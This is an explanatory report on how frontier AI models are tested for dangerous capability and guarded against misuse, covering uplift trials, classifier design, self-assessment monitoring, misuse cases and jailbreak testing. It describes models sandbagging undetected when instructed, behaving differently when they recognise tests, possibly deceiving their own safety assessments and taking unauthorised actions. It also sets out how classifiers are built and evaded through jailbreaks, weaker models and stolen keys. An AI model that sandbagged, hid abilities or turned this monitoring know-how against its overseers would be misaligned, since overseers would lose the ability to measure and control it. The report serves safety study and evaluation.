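Suppose 20 people in a trial use a model and 20 do not, and four people in each group succeed. The success rate is 20% in both groups, so the model seems to make no difference.

That result is very uncertain. The standard error of the difference between two groups' success rates is √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂), where p is each group's success rate and n is the number of people in it. Here that is √(0.2 × 0.8/20 + 0.2 × 0.8/20), or about 0.13. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors in each direction, so the true difference could be anywhere from 25 percentage points worse to 25 points better. The trial therefore can't rule out that the model raises the success rate from 20% to 45%.

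Now suppose the model really does raise the success rate from 20% to 30%. This would matter a great deal, since 50% more people would succeed. A trial with 20 people in each group would give a statistically significant result at most about one time in ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, the researchers would need roughly 290 people in each group.

A small trial can detect a very large effect, such as when nearly everyone with the model succeeds and nearly everyone without it fails. But a finding of "no significant uplift" from a few dozen people doesn't mean there was no uplift. Active Site's trial had nearly four times as many participants as this example but ran into the same problem, because so few people in either group finished.

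Larger trials cost more and take longer, and the participants are still a stand-in for real attackers. They are volunteers working on safe tasks for a limited time. A determined group might keep trying for a year, and would probably get better at using the model.

### Bringing out a model's full ability

A test score depends on the tester's effort as well as the model's ability. *Elicitation* is the work of bringing out everything a model can do. AISI tries different instructions and settings, trains the model further on similar tasks, and builds software around it (scaffolding) that lets it do things like search the internet or manage files. Even so, AISI wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to match what a well-motivated attacker might get from a model. Elicitation can also inflate a score if testers practise on the test questions, so AISI keeps practice tasks separate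 from test tasks.

Refusals can also hide what a model is able to do, so Anthropic gave its red-teamers a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1.

This version came from an earlier point in training than the released model, and it still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks. Anthropic also suspects that some of its scientific weaknesses were worse than the released model's. The experts may therefore have underestimated Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic says this modestly reduces its confidence in its assessment.

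A model's scores also depend on how much time and computing power it is given. In one test that Anthropic ran with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, Mythos 5.1 had to predict how well biological sequences would perform and then design better ones. Human participants had two to three hours. The model had two hours of tool use and one million tokens (short pieces of text). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $40 for a million tokens of output from the next version, and a well-funded team could spend thousands of times as much. Anthropic also gave Mythos 5.1 a day, two million tokens and eight marked reports on an older model's attempts, and it improved on every measure. The reports may account for much of the improvement, but the model's first scores were clearly not the best it could do.

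For these reasons, a model's failure on a test is weaker evidence than its success. A model that completes a task has the ability, unless someone leaked the answers or marked the test incorrectly. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the tester may have used poor instructions, too little time or a version of the model that did not show its full ability. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

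Krueger's point is right about whole systems but a little too strong for individual abilities. If skilled testers spend weeks on a model and it still can't do easy versions of a task, it very probably can't do the hard version. But this argument works only if the model's abilities are far below the dangerous level, and that gap narrows as models improve. Zhang notes that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in the same month, it warned that it might soon be unable to clearly rule out that a model had reached the next capability threshold.

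### What Anthropic found in biology

By 2026 Anthropic was treating its strongest models as able to help people make known chemical and biological weapons, so its tests mattered most for novel weapons. In February, it judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet uplift well-resourced groups trying to make them. In June, it judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift" well-resourced attackers but had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic said this judgement was much less clear than those it had made for previous models.

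Anthropic had reworded the threshold in between. Mythos 5 might not have crossed the February version either, since that version required a weapon far more destructive than COVID-19. But it would have been much harder for Anthropic to argue that the model hadn't crossed it.

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 gives the fullest account of the evidence behind one of these decisions. The main results were:

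| Test | Result for Mythos 5.1 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions that include images | 0.58 | Experts averaged 0.221, and Mythos 5 scored 0.59 |
| Two long virology planning tasks | 0.81 and 0.87 | Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable |
| Predicting how well sequences perform | Above the 90th percentile of human participants | 57 people from the leading edge of the US job market in the field |
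| Biology experts' ratings of the model's help | Median of 2 out of 4 | Equal to or lower than Mythos 5, according to experts who tested both |
| Chemistry experts' ratings | Two on a par with a knowledgeable expert, one 0 | No expert has yet given any model a 4 |

The automated scores are high enough that Anthropic would have had difficulty arguing from them alone that the model was below the threshold. It relied mainly on reports from people who had worked with the model. They said that it rarely produced new ideas, tended to settle on the same design whatever they asked, and accepted weak questions instead of challenging them. It almost never invented citations, but it sometimes misreported a real paper's findings, and it presented guesses as firm figures. Anthropic concluded that a model with these faults could not stand in for a world-leading specialist.

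One exercise suggests the opposite. Anthropic and Frontier Design Group formed five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models. The teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best team of generalists beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

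Anthropic and its partner agree that the generalists largely overcame the gap in expertise. This is close to the substitution the threshold describes. But there were only five teams, and the task was to write a defensive plan that nobody had to carry out. An ordinary specialist with a doctorate is also easier to replace than one of the few world-leading specialists Anthropic has in mind.

### Is the evidence strong enough?

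Critics outside the company accept that Mythos 5.1 probably did not cross the threshold, but object that the finding is based on too few people. The human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three of them rated the model in chemistry.

A small calculation supports the objection. Suppose a model could provide decisive help in one out of ten weapons scenarios. If three experts tried one scenario each, the chance that all three would miss such a scenario is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. Using more experts, or having each try many scenarios, would lower that chance. The critics also want new automated tests, since expert panels may be too slow when developers have little time before release. They think the sequence design test gave the model too small a budget.

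Anthropic says that automated tests are necessary but not sufficient for models this capable, so it also relies on experts. It applied wider biological safeguards to Mythos 5.1 than to its weaker models, even though it judged that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold. Those safeguards would still be in place if the judgement was wrong, but they don't make the judgement more reliable.

The evaluation of Mythos 5.2 in November involved more people. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which 16 participants worked on each of two scenarios, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare earths. Thirteen of the 16 said they could not have finished the first scenario within the allotted 16 hours without the model, and 14 of 16 said the same of the second. Graders estimated that the work done with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working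 days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model from September. The model seems to have helped people produce plans quickly, but no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

Anthropic again decided that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, agrees. He thinks such a small improvement is unlikely to have taken the model over the threshold, but he isn't convinced that this way of testing will give warning before a model crosses it. He also wants Anthropic to explain what higher result would have changed its decision. This is a fair request, because if nobody names such a result beforehand, each model can be slightly better than the last without any of them clearly being the one that crossed.

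### What developers found in cybersecurity

The findings on cyberattacks are more alarming, and the evidence for them is more direct. OpenAI based its August warning about Astra on test results and expert assessments. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published when it released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, confirms the Critical rating. Its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only the High threshold.

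Anthropic's models had also become very capable. In June, the company reported that Mythos 5 scored far higher than Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as exploit development, but only modestly higher than Mythos Preview, which it had withheld in April. In September, Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test it reported, but saw no sign that Opus 5.5 could develop novel offensive capabilities.

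These findings don't show that OpenAI's model was more dangerous. A model could meet OpenAI's Critical threshold by using familiar kinds of attack to exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems, whereas Anthropic's finding was about novel capabilities. The companies also used different tests. Comparing the models would require running the same tests on both, with the same tools and amount of computing power.

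### When a model recognises a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Test scenarios often look artificial, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would in real use.

Evaluation awareness, where a model recognizes that it is being tested, most weakens tests of how the model chooses to behave. The model might follow the rules only because it thinks it is being tested. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic says that one limitation of its misalignment assessment is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

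A model could distort a test of its abilities only by underperforming, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could do this without detection when testers instructed it to. This is evidence that the model can hide an ability, but not that it does so unprompted. Testers therefore can't assume that sandbagging would be visible in the results.

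This probably weakens the findings on novel weapons only a little. A model trying to seem weak in biology would be unlikely to outscore nine in ten human participants on a sequence prediction task. Anthropic also saw weaknesses in the ordinary version of Mythos 5.1 similar to those the experts reported. More selective sandbagging, where the model does well on technical exercises but withholds its best ideas from someone planning a weapon, would fit the evidence better and be harder to rule out. Further training offers a partial check, because a little training on similar tasks might produce a sudden improvement in a model that has been holding back.

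### When the tests become too easy

A test is *saturated* when models do so well on it that it no longer separates a capable model from a much more capable one. Similarly, a thermometer that stops at 40 degrees Celsius can't distinguish a fever of 41 degrees from one of 42.

In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit on what the model could do. It couldn't find one because it didn't have enough tasks that were too hard for the model. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on mistakes the model made with subtle instructions and open-ended research, and partly on information from Anthropic.

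Anthropic's models also exceeded the highest human scores on many of its automated tests of AI research, so the company didn't run those tests on Mythos 5.1. To judge whether Mythos 5.1 could replace its researchers, Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's experience of working with the model. By November, METR (2026) was also relying partly on a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic researcher to assess Mythos 5.2. Its other main evidence was a task in which the model had to speed up the training of a small language model.

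Saturation weakens a finding that a model is below a threshold much more than evaluation awareness currently does. To rule out an ability, a developer needs a test that the model fails, and models no longer fail saturated tests. Anthropic still has such failures in biology, but they come mostly from the judgement of small groups of experts. The model's remaining weaknesses, such as a lack of original ideas and poor judgement about what will work, are also the hardest for an automated test to measure.

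## How does automated misuse detection work?

Once tests suggest that a model could help someone cause serious harm, the developer has to find the few users who want that help among the millions who don't. No single check does this well. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, reports that its members typically combine several layers of protection.

### One conversation, layer by layer

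Suppose a pharmacology student asks Claude how a compound in snake venom lowers blood pressure. The question is harmless, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by studying venom, but a detector might react to it because it is about a toxin. Anthropic has described the layers such a question could pass through, but its documents cover different models and dates, so a real conversation might not pass through all of them.

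Access checks come before the model receives the question. Anthropic does not offer Claude in some countries, and it reserves some models for vetted people and organisations. An account may also be exempt from some of the later checks.

Next, classifiers score the question, and then the answer as the model writes it. Anthropic can run several classifiers at once, each trained to detect a different kind of harm. If a score passes the cut-off, the system may block the answer or adjust how Claude responds. On Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, the system hands a flagged biology request to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. Anthropic calls this a *fallback*. The model may also decline on its own because of its refusal training.

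Offline monitoring begins once the student has an answer. Nobody is waiting, so a developer can use a slower, more capable model than in real time, and can compare the conversation with others from the same account. If the monitor flags something serious, a person may review it, and the developer can then act on the account. ConductAtlas' *Safeguards Team Monitoring and Enforcement*, which reproduces part of Anthropic's usage policy, lists slowing, suspending or ending a user's access as options.

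Blocking in real time can prevent harm, but a malicious user can learn from each block what the classifier reacts to. Offline monitoring doesn't reveal this, but the user already has the answer by the time anything is flagged. How much this delay matters depends on the threat. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic assumed that a non-expert making a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, which would give the company time to notice and cut off the account. Some of the cyberattacks that Anthropic later investigated took only hours from first access to mass data theft.

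In its February report, Anthropic said it had given offline monitoring less emphasis because it was not "actionable enough to prioritize", but by June the company was using a new and much cheaper form.

### From written rules to a classifier

Anthropic trains its main real-time classifiers from a written list of what is allowed and forbidden, which it calls a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the method. The developer first writes the rules in ordinary language. One might allow help with college chemistry homework, and another might forbid help with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons. A language model then uses the rules to write a very large number of example requests and answers, both allowed and forbidden. The developer adds altered copies of these examples and a large pool of ordinary harmless text, and trains the classifier to tell the forbidden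 examples from the rest.

With this method, the developer doesn't have to collect real requests for help with weapons, which are rare. When a new threat appears, the developer can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain the classifier. But the classifier learns what counts as harmful only from the rules, so it will probably let through a danger that their writers didn't think of or chose to leave out.

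The 2025 system had one classifier for requests and another for answers. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks in testing from 86% to 4.4%. But it also increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

Separate classifiers for the question and the answer could also miss harmful answers that look innocent without the question. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with a single "exchange" classifier that scores each part of the answer together with the question. This worked better but used about 50% more compute than the pair.

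They reduced the compute needed in two ways. The simpler was to put a small classifier in front of a large one. The small classifier, which uses about a third as much compute, screens every exchange and passes on only the roughly 10% that it flags. If the large classifier uses one unit of compute per exchange, then 100 exchanges take about 33 units for the small classifier and 10 for the large one, or 43 in total instead of 100. The small classifier can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because its flags lead to a second check instead of a refusal.

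The other saving came from a *probe*, a very simple classifier that uses calculations the model has already done. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers, called activations, that it normally discards. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here *a* is the list of activations, *w* and *b* are values that the probe learns from labelled examples, and σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1. During training, Cunningham and colleagues also averaged the totals over consecutive tokens so that one odd word would not mark a whole answer as harmful. In the final system, the probe screens everything, and a larger classifier combined with a probe assesses whatever it flags.

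| System | Added computing cost | Share of traffic refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers (2025) | 23.7% | 0.38% |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026) | About 1% | 0.05% |

On ten million exchanges, the improvement would cut flags from 38,000 to 5,000. Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless requests, but the paper describes it as the flag rate in a *shadow deployment*, in which a system scores real traffic without blocking anyone. The two rates would be almost the same if nearly all the flagged requests were harmless, which is likely, but a flag rate can't establish that.

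A classifier that takes little compute to run may not be robust. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its automated attacker had matched or beaten the best human attacks on three generations of its biology classifiers.

### Where to put the cut-off

A classifier produces a score, and the developer decides how high the score must be before the system acts. Lowering this cut-off catches more misuse but also blocks more legitimate science.

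Cunningham and colleagues set the large classifier's cut-off based on the false alarms they could accept, so that it would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. For the small classifier, they considered the misuse they wanted to catch and set the cut-off low enough to flag the vast majority of their own red-teaming examples.

A simple rule shows why a developer might accept many false alarms. Let *p* be the probability that a request is dangerous, *H* the expected harm from answering a dangerous request and *C* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking does less damage on average when

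p × H > (1 − p) × C

Let *H* be the harm from answering a dangerous request and *C* the harm from blocking a harmless one. If *H* is 10,000 times *C*, the developer should block any request with more than about a one in 10,000 chance of being dangerous. Nearly all the requests it blocks near that threshold will be harmless. However, nobody knows *H*, and *C* includes more than users' annoyance, since blocking medical research can also lead to deaths.

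Anthropic applied this reasoning when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company expected many false positives but thought waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people with no interest in biology. The system blocked clearly harmful requests, *dual-use* requests (those that could serve good or bad ends), and a wide *safety margin* of requests that were very probably harmless. The student's question about venom could easily have fallen into that margin.

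On 7 August 2026 Anthropic introduced a new classifier for Fable 5 that, in its tests, reduced the number of biology-related requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Users could now ask about symptoms, laboratory results and biology they were studying with far fewer interruptions. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

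For this revision, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Changing only the cut-off would have reduced one kind of mistake but increased the other, whereas a classifier that separates the two groups better can make fewer of both. Anthropic says it checked that the new version would still generally react to harmful and dual-use requests. But its announcement gives a figure only for the fallbacks, so outsiders can't tell whether the change let more misuse through.

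### Exemptions for vetted users

Even a better classifier can't tell a vaccine researcher from an attacker who asks the same question, so for such requests the developer needs to know who is asking. People who make live vaccines, for example, have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and an attacker can describe a dangerous project as ordinary research.

Anthropic therefore exempts some users from its real-time classifiers after checking them by hand. In its February 2026 risk report, it said that one large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions. A few hundred other users also had them. Claude Gov, a version for people with US Secret or Top Secret clearance, does not require the classifiers, and Anthropic was willing to serve as many authorised users as it had capacity for. Millions of people hold such clearances, though they can reach this version only through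 secure government networks.

The company tightened its exemption rules in November 2025. In large organisations, it now grants exemptions to individual employees who can show they need them, instead of to everyone, and it considers whether the organisation's work could itself substantially increase the risk of harm. A newer scheme, the Life Sciences Verification Program, gives professionals in the field access to several Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards.

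These models probably can't be useful in medicine without exemptions, but each exemption replaces a technical check with trust in a person and in the security of their login details. Anthropic pays outside firms to search criminal markets for leaked access keys, including those of exempt organisations. Exemptions can also cover more users than intended. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use left contractors' chats outside the biology classifiers for a period.

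### A model that reviews its own conversations

Anthropic's new form of offline monitoring is *self-assessment*, in which the model rates the conversation it has just had. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. After each answer, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to consider whether the conversation was safe. Claude then records whether the user made a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it, and whether Claude refused, along with a one-sentence reason.

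The method takes little extra computing because the model that has just answered still has its intermediate calculations from the conversation in memory. It needs to process only the instruction and write a few tokens, whereas a separate monitor would have to read the whole conversation from the beginning. *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), puts the extra computing on real traffic at less than 2%.

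In the training the article describes, Claude Mythos Preview acted as a teacher, applying the full safety rules to sample conversations and writing example assessments. Claude learned to imitate these, then practised with rewards for, among other things, choosing the right category of harm and giving a priority close to the teacher's. When Anthropic left all examples of cyberattacks or fraud out of the training data, Claude still caught nearly as many of them in tests. It had evidently learned something more general than a list of forbidden subjects, which matters because a classifier built from written rules is weakest on harms the rules omit.

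Zhang and colleagues found that, at a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment on Fable 5 caught 78% of the conversations a stronger classifier had marked as possibly harmful and 94% of those marked as high priority. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, not how much real misuse the method catches.

An invented example shows how large the difference could be. Suppose the stronger classifier flags 100 conversations, of which 80 are harmful, and misses another ten harmful ones, so 90 are harmful in all. Self-assessment flags 78 of the 100. At worst, those 78 include all 20 harmless conversations and self-assessment also misses the other ten harmful ones, so it catches 58 of the 90, or 64%. At best, all 78 are harmful and it catches the other ten too, for a total of 88, or 98%. The agreement rate is 78% in both cases. The lower figure deserves some weight, because a model trained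 on a stronger model's judgements will probably miss what that model misses.

More capable models are much better at self-assessment. In a test of four models of different sizes, again at a 1% false-positive rate, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%. Self-assessment should therefore improve as models do, but it gives little protection on the small, cheap models that people may turn to when stronger ones block them.

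Anthropic's system collects the flags from self-assessment and groups them by organisation each day. Accounts with several serious flags in a day go to the safety team. A customer with permission to look for flaws in a particular piece of software can have that work put on an allow-list. The system then ignores that work but still flags attacks on anything else. Anthropic doesn't use self-assessment to block answers. When it tried this in tests, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because they could adjust their requests after each block.

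The method's results in practice are more persuasive than its agreement rate. Zhang and colleagues report that since June it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. In one case, according to 凤凰网, it found more than 100,000 serious child abuse violations from a single customer, and Anthropic sent evidence to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September it led the company to a group using Claude to automate romance and investment scams.

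Self-assessment is less suited to detecting misalignment, because a model willing to deceive people in its answers could also deceive them in its assessments. It has still recorded some cases in which Claude took actions the user had not authorised.

### Why most flags are false

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when it searches for something rare. Suppose that 100 of ten million conversations are dangerous, and that a detector catches 94% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 94 dangerous conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 1,000 would be correct.

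Now suppose the developer runs a second check on everything flagged, and this check keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones.

| Stage | Dangerous conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the detector | 94 | About 100,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| After the second check | About 85 | About 1,000 | About 1 in 13 |

The second check makes human review possible. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each conversation, the first set of flags would take nearly 17,000 hours to review and the second about 180. However, the second check misses nine conversations in addition to the six that the detector missed.

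The calculation assumes that the second check can recognise most of the detector's mistakes. If both are language models trained on similar rules, they may well make the same mistakes. A second check that kept 10% of the false flags would leave about 10,000 of them, and fewer than one in 100 of the remaining flags would be right. A stronger model, or one with different information, is therefore a better second check than another copy of the detector.

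An account's history is one source of different information. Suppose a harmless user has ten conversations in a day, each with an independent 1% chance of a false flag. The chance of three or more flags is about one in 9,000, while someone who spends the day seeking help with an attack would probably collect many. This is a good reason to group flags by account before anyone reviews them.

False flags on the same user tend to be correlated. A toxicologist asks about toxins every day, so a detector that wrongly flags one of her conversations will probably flag the next one too. Grouping removes a lot of random error, but it can push the legitimate experts whom classifiers already inconvenience to the top of the reviewers' list. An allow-list or a verified account helps because it gives reviewers a reason to expect those requests.

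### Privacy and data retention

To compare a user's conversations, a developer has to keep some record of them. Many businesses don't want this, and some have *zero-retention* agreements under which Anthropic does not store their conversations. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but Anthropic can't look back over several weeks and notice that a series of harmless-looking requests adds up to something dangerous. Anthropic found that people it was trying to keep out had abused these agreements.

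In August 2026 Anthropic was moving towards keeping conversations with its most capable models for 30 days. In November it opened a test version of a possible compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, to business customers. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, reports that it detects misuse spread across many requests while the data stays in the customer's own cloud storage. This seems reasonable where the customer is honest and the danger is a rogue employee or a stolen key.

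Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024) describes Clio, an earlier tool that relied on summaries. Clio extracts features from each conversation and shows broad patterns in what people ask, much as Google does with search trends. Anthropic used it to study ordinary use of Claude and to find new groups of malicious users. Summaries expose less about each person than full conversations do, but an investigator will usually need the conversation itself to judge whether a particular user is dangerous.

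Critics object to the secrecy as well as the storage. ConductAtlas points out that Anthropic can change a model's output without notifying the user, and the headline of the Phoenix article calls self-assessment secret, round-the-clock monitoring. The practice is easier to defend for large-scale fraud or weapons than for minor breaches of a usage policy. A developer could publish how many conversations its staff read and how many accounts it bans by mistake, which would answer part of the objection without helping attackers.

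### What detection has found

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (10 September 2026) is the fullest recent account of real cases. It covers operations that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including cyberattacks, surveillance, propaganda, fraud and biology. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable or new, so they don't show what typical misuse looks like.

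In the most serious cybersecurity case, a group whose methods and targets were consistent with Russian state espionage used AI in every stage of its operations against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It had also automated the rebuilding of its software whenever security products detected it. In another case, criminals suspected of belonging to the ShinyHunters collective stole data from a software company and about 200 of its customers. They also stole a victim's access key for an AI service and used it for roughly three weeks to attack others. An access check is little use against a stolen key, because the account belongs to a legitimate customer.

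Anthropic concludes that an attack's sophistication is no longer a good clue to who is behind it, since individuals can now run campaigns that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. This makes detection both harder and more important, because a developer can't concentrate on a few well-resourced groups if a lone criminal can do similar damage.

A fraud case shows the limits of examining one conversation at a time. An app studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps that advertised real people but relied heavily on characters played by Claude. Over two weeks in April, more than 4,700 of these characters talked to at least 25,000 people. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-playing service, and no single conversation showed the deception or how the studio made money from it. The studio also used other companies' models for separate tasks, so no developer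 could see the whole operation from its own traffic. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with the other companies.

The biology cases are the most useful for judging classifiers. In one, a research group was working on making a dangerous pathogen more harmful. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the group used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had considered too weak to need those protections. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mostly clerical help. The classifiers kept the group away from the models that could have helped most, but did not stop it from using Claude.

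Classifiers blocked much less in other cases. One account resold access to more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom used Opus 5 to write a grant application in about an hour. The application was for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The research aimed to weaken a virus, although the knowledge could also help someone strengthen one, and the classifiers did not block it. Two other researchers worked on new toxins, largely for medical purposes, within state-supported programmes. The classifiers mostly did not block their work either, and Anthropic says this was by design, because the classifiers are meant to stop novices from making known weapons.

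Anthropic banned the toxin researchers' accounts in May 2026 for using Claude from places where it isn't available, not for the content of their research. The company concludes that classifiers alone can't protect dual-use science, and that developers also need to verify users and store data. It already favoured these policies, but the cases support its conclusion. A classifier that blocked the toxin work would also have blocked the search for new painkillers, and no one can reliably tell from the text of a request what a scientist intends to do with the answer.

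Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. So the cases above don't show that foreign laboratories are using Claude mainly for weapons.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all reported *illicit distillation*, in which a company secretly collects huge numbers of a model's answers to train a rival model. According to Anthropic's report, OpenAI has drawn attention to this since early 2025, and Google published a tracker of such attacks in 2026. Anthropic attributes campaigns to seven laboratories in China. Distillation harms Anthropic commercially, but it is also a safety problem because the rival model gains abilities without the safeguards. Anthropic says the rival model can gain dangerous abilities even if the stolen answers contain little about biology or hacking.

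In preparing its threat report, Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models apart from one distillation case. Strong safeguards may be the reason, as the company suggests for cyberattacks. But Fable 5 was available for only part of the period covered, Mythos models went only to vetted users, and a threat report can include only misuse that somebody detected. Developers could estimate how much misuse they miss by having testers carry out harmless imitations of it on ordinary accounts, without warning the monitoring team, and counting how many the team detects.

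## How are safeguards tested before release?

Safeguard tests measure how much of a model's dangerous ability attackers can still reach once its protections are on.

### What testers measure

The simplest test result, whether anyone finds a jailbreak, reveals little on its own, because when enough people try, someone usually succeeds at least partly. In early 2025, Anthropic publicly challenged people to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons past an experimental set of classifiers. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (May 2025) says that 339 people got past the classifiers on the first question, but only four did so on all eight.

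Developers measure how many questions a jailbreak works on. A *universal jailbreak* works on most questions in a field, while a narrow one may work on only one. Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks because it expects a non-expert making a weapon to need answers to dozens of questions.

A third measure is effort, counted in hours of work or messages sent. The four people who finished the challenge each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Even after answering seven questions, they needed at least three more hours to answer the last one.

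A jailbreak also has to produce useful answers. Anthropic scored the answers by counting details that an unprotected model usually gives. Averaged over the eight questions, successful jailbreaks scored 4.8 points and the unprotected model scored 7.0. This gap probably overstates how much the jailbreaks weakened the model, because participants moved on as soon as they reached the passing score. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored higher than the unprotected ones.

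Anthropic tested usefulness more directly in a trial that asked 24 novices to plan how to acquire a virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had an unprotected model, and eight had a protected model with an expert-developed jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet-only group, while the group with the unprotected model did significantly better than both. With groups this small, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from the jailbreak. The trial does show that this jailbreak recovered much less than the model's full ability, but Anthropic warns against assuming the same of other jailbreaks.

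The last measure is how fast the developer can repair a weakness. Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, trained a new classifier on variations of the older half, and tested it on the newer half. The attacks' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the false-positive rate on one set of harmless, graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took an hour or two, although putting a new classifier into service could take days.

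In 2026 Anthropic drafted a cybersecurity scale that combines several of these measures. The scale rates a jailbreak from 0 to 4 by how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain it. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic can raise a rating if, for example, the jailbreak can't be fixed soon, but can't lower one.

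A rating on this scale can go out of date. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that leads a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious just before then, but today it would rate zero because every security scanner detects the flaw.

### Who does the testing

Developers use four main kinds of tester, which differ in cost, coverage and independence.

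| Testers | Cost | Coverage | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house teams | Salaries | Deep knowledge of the system, but few people | Lowest, since they work for the developer |
| Paid outside experts | Fees, whether or not they find anything | Specialist skills, usually for a limited time | Higher, though the developer usually chooses and pays them |
| Public bug bounties | Mostly rewards for success | Many people and styles of attack, with uneven effort | Participants gain by finding faults, but the developer sets the rules |
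| Automated systems | Computing, plus the work of building them | Many attempts in a short time, within what the attacking model can devise | Depends on who runs them |

A bug bounty can be cheap. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that the 2025 challenge produced more than 300,000 chats and that Anthropic paid four teams a total of $55,000, or less than 20 cents a chat. One team used a universal jailbreak, one used a borderline-universal jailbreak, and the other two used several separate jailbreaks. HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes, says there were 339 participants in total, but Anthropic says 339 participants passed the first question, so the share of entrants who succeeded is uncertain.

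Anthropic's standing bounty programme offered between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak related to weapons. The company calculated that the top reward would pay a skilled person who needed 50 hours about $520 an hour. That may be enough to attract honest researchers, but a person who finds a jailbreak could also sell it privately. Anthropic therefore planned to watch black markets for signs that jailbreaks were worth more than it was paying. The bounty also lets Anthropic check whether its monitoring detects the participants' attacks.

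Paid and government experts can find more weaknesses if the developer shows them how the safeguards work. Anthropic gave testers from the US and UK governments direct access to classifier scores, and was in daily contact with them at critical times. An ordinary attacker would not have this help, so may find the same weaknesses harder to discover. But the developer wants to find weaknesses before attackers do, and an attacker may have months to make up for knowing less.

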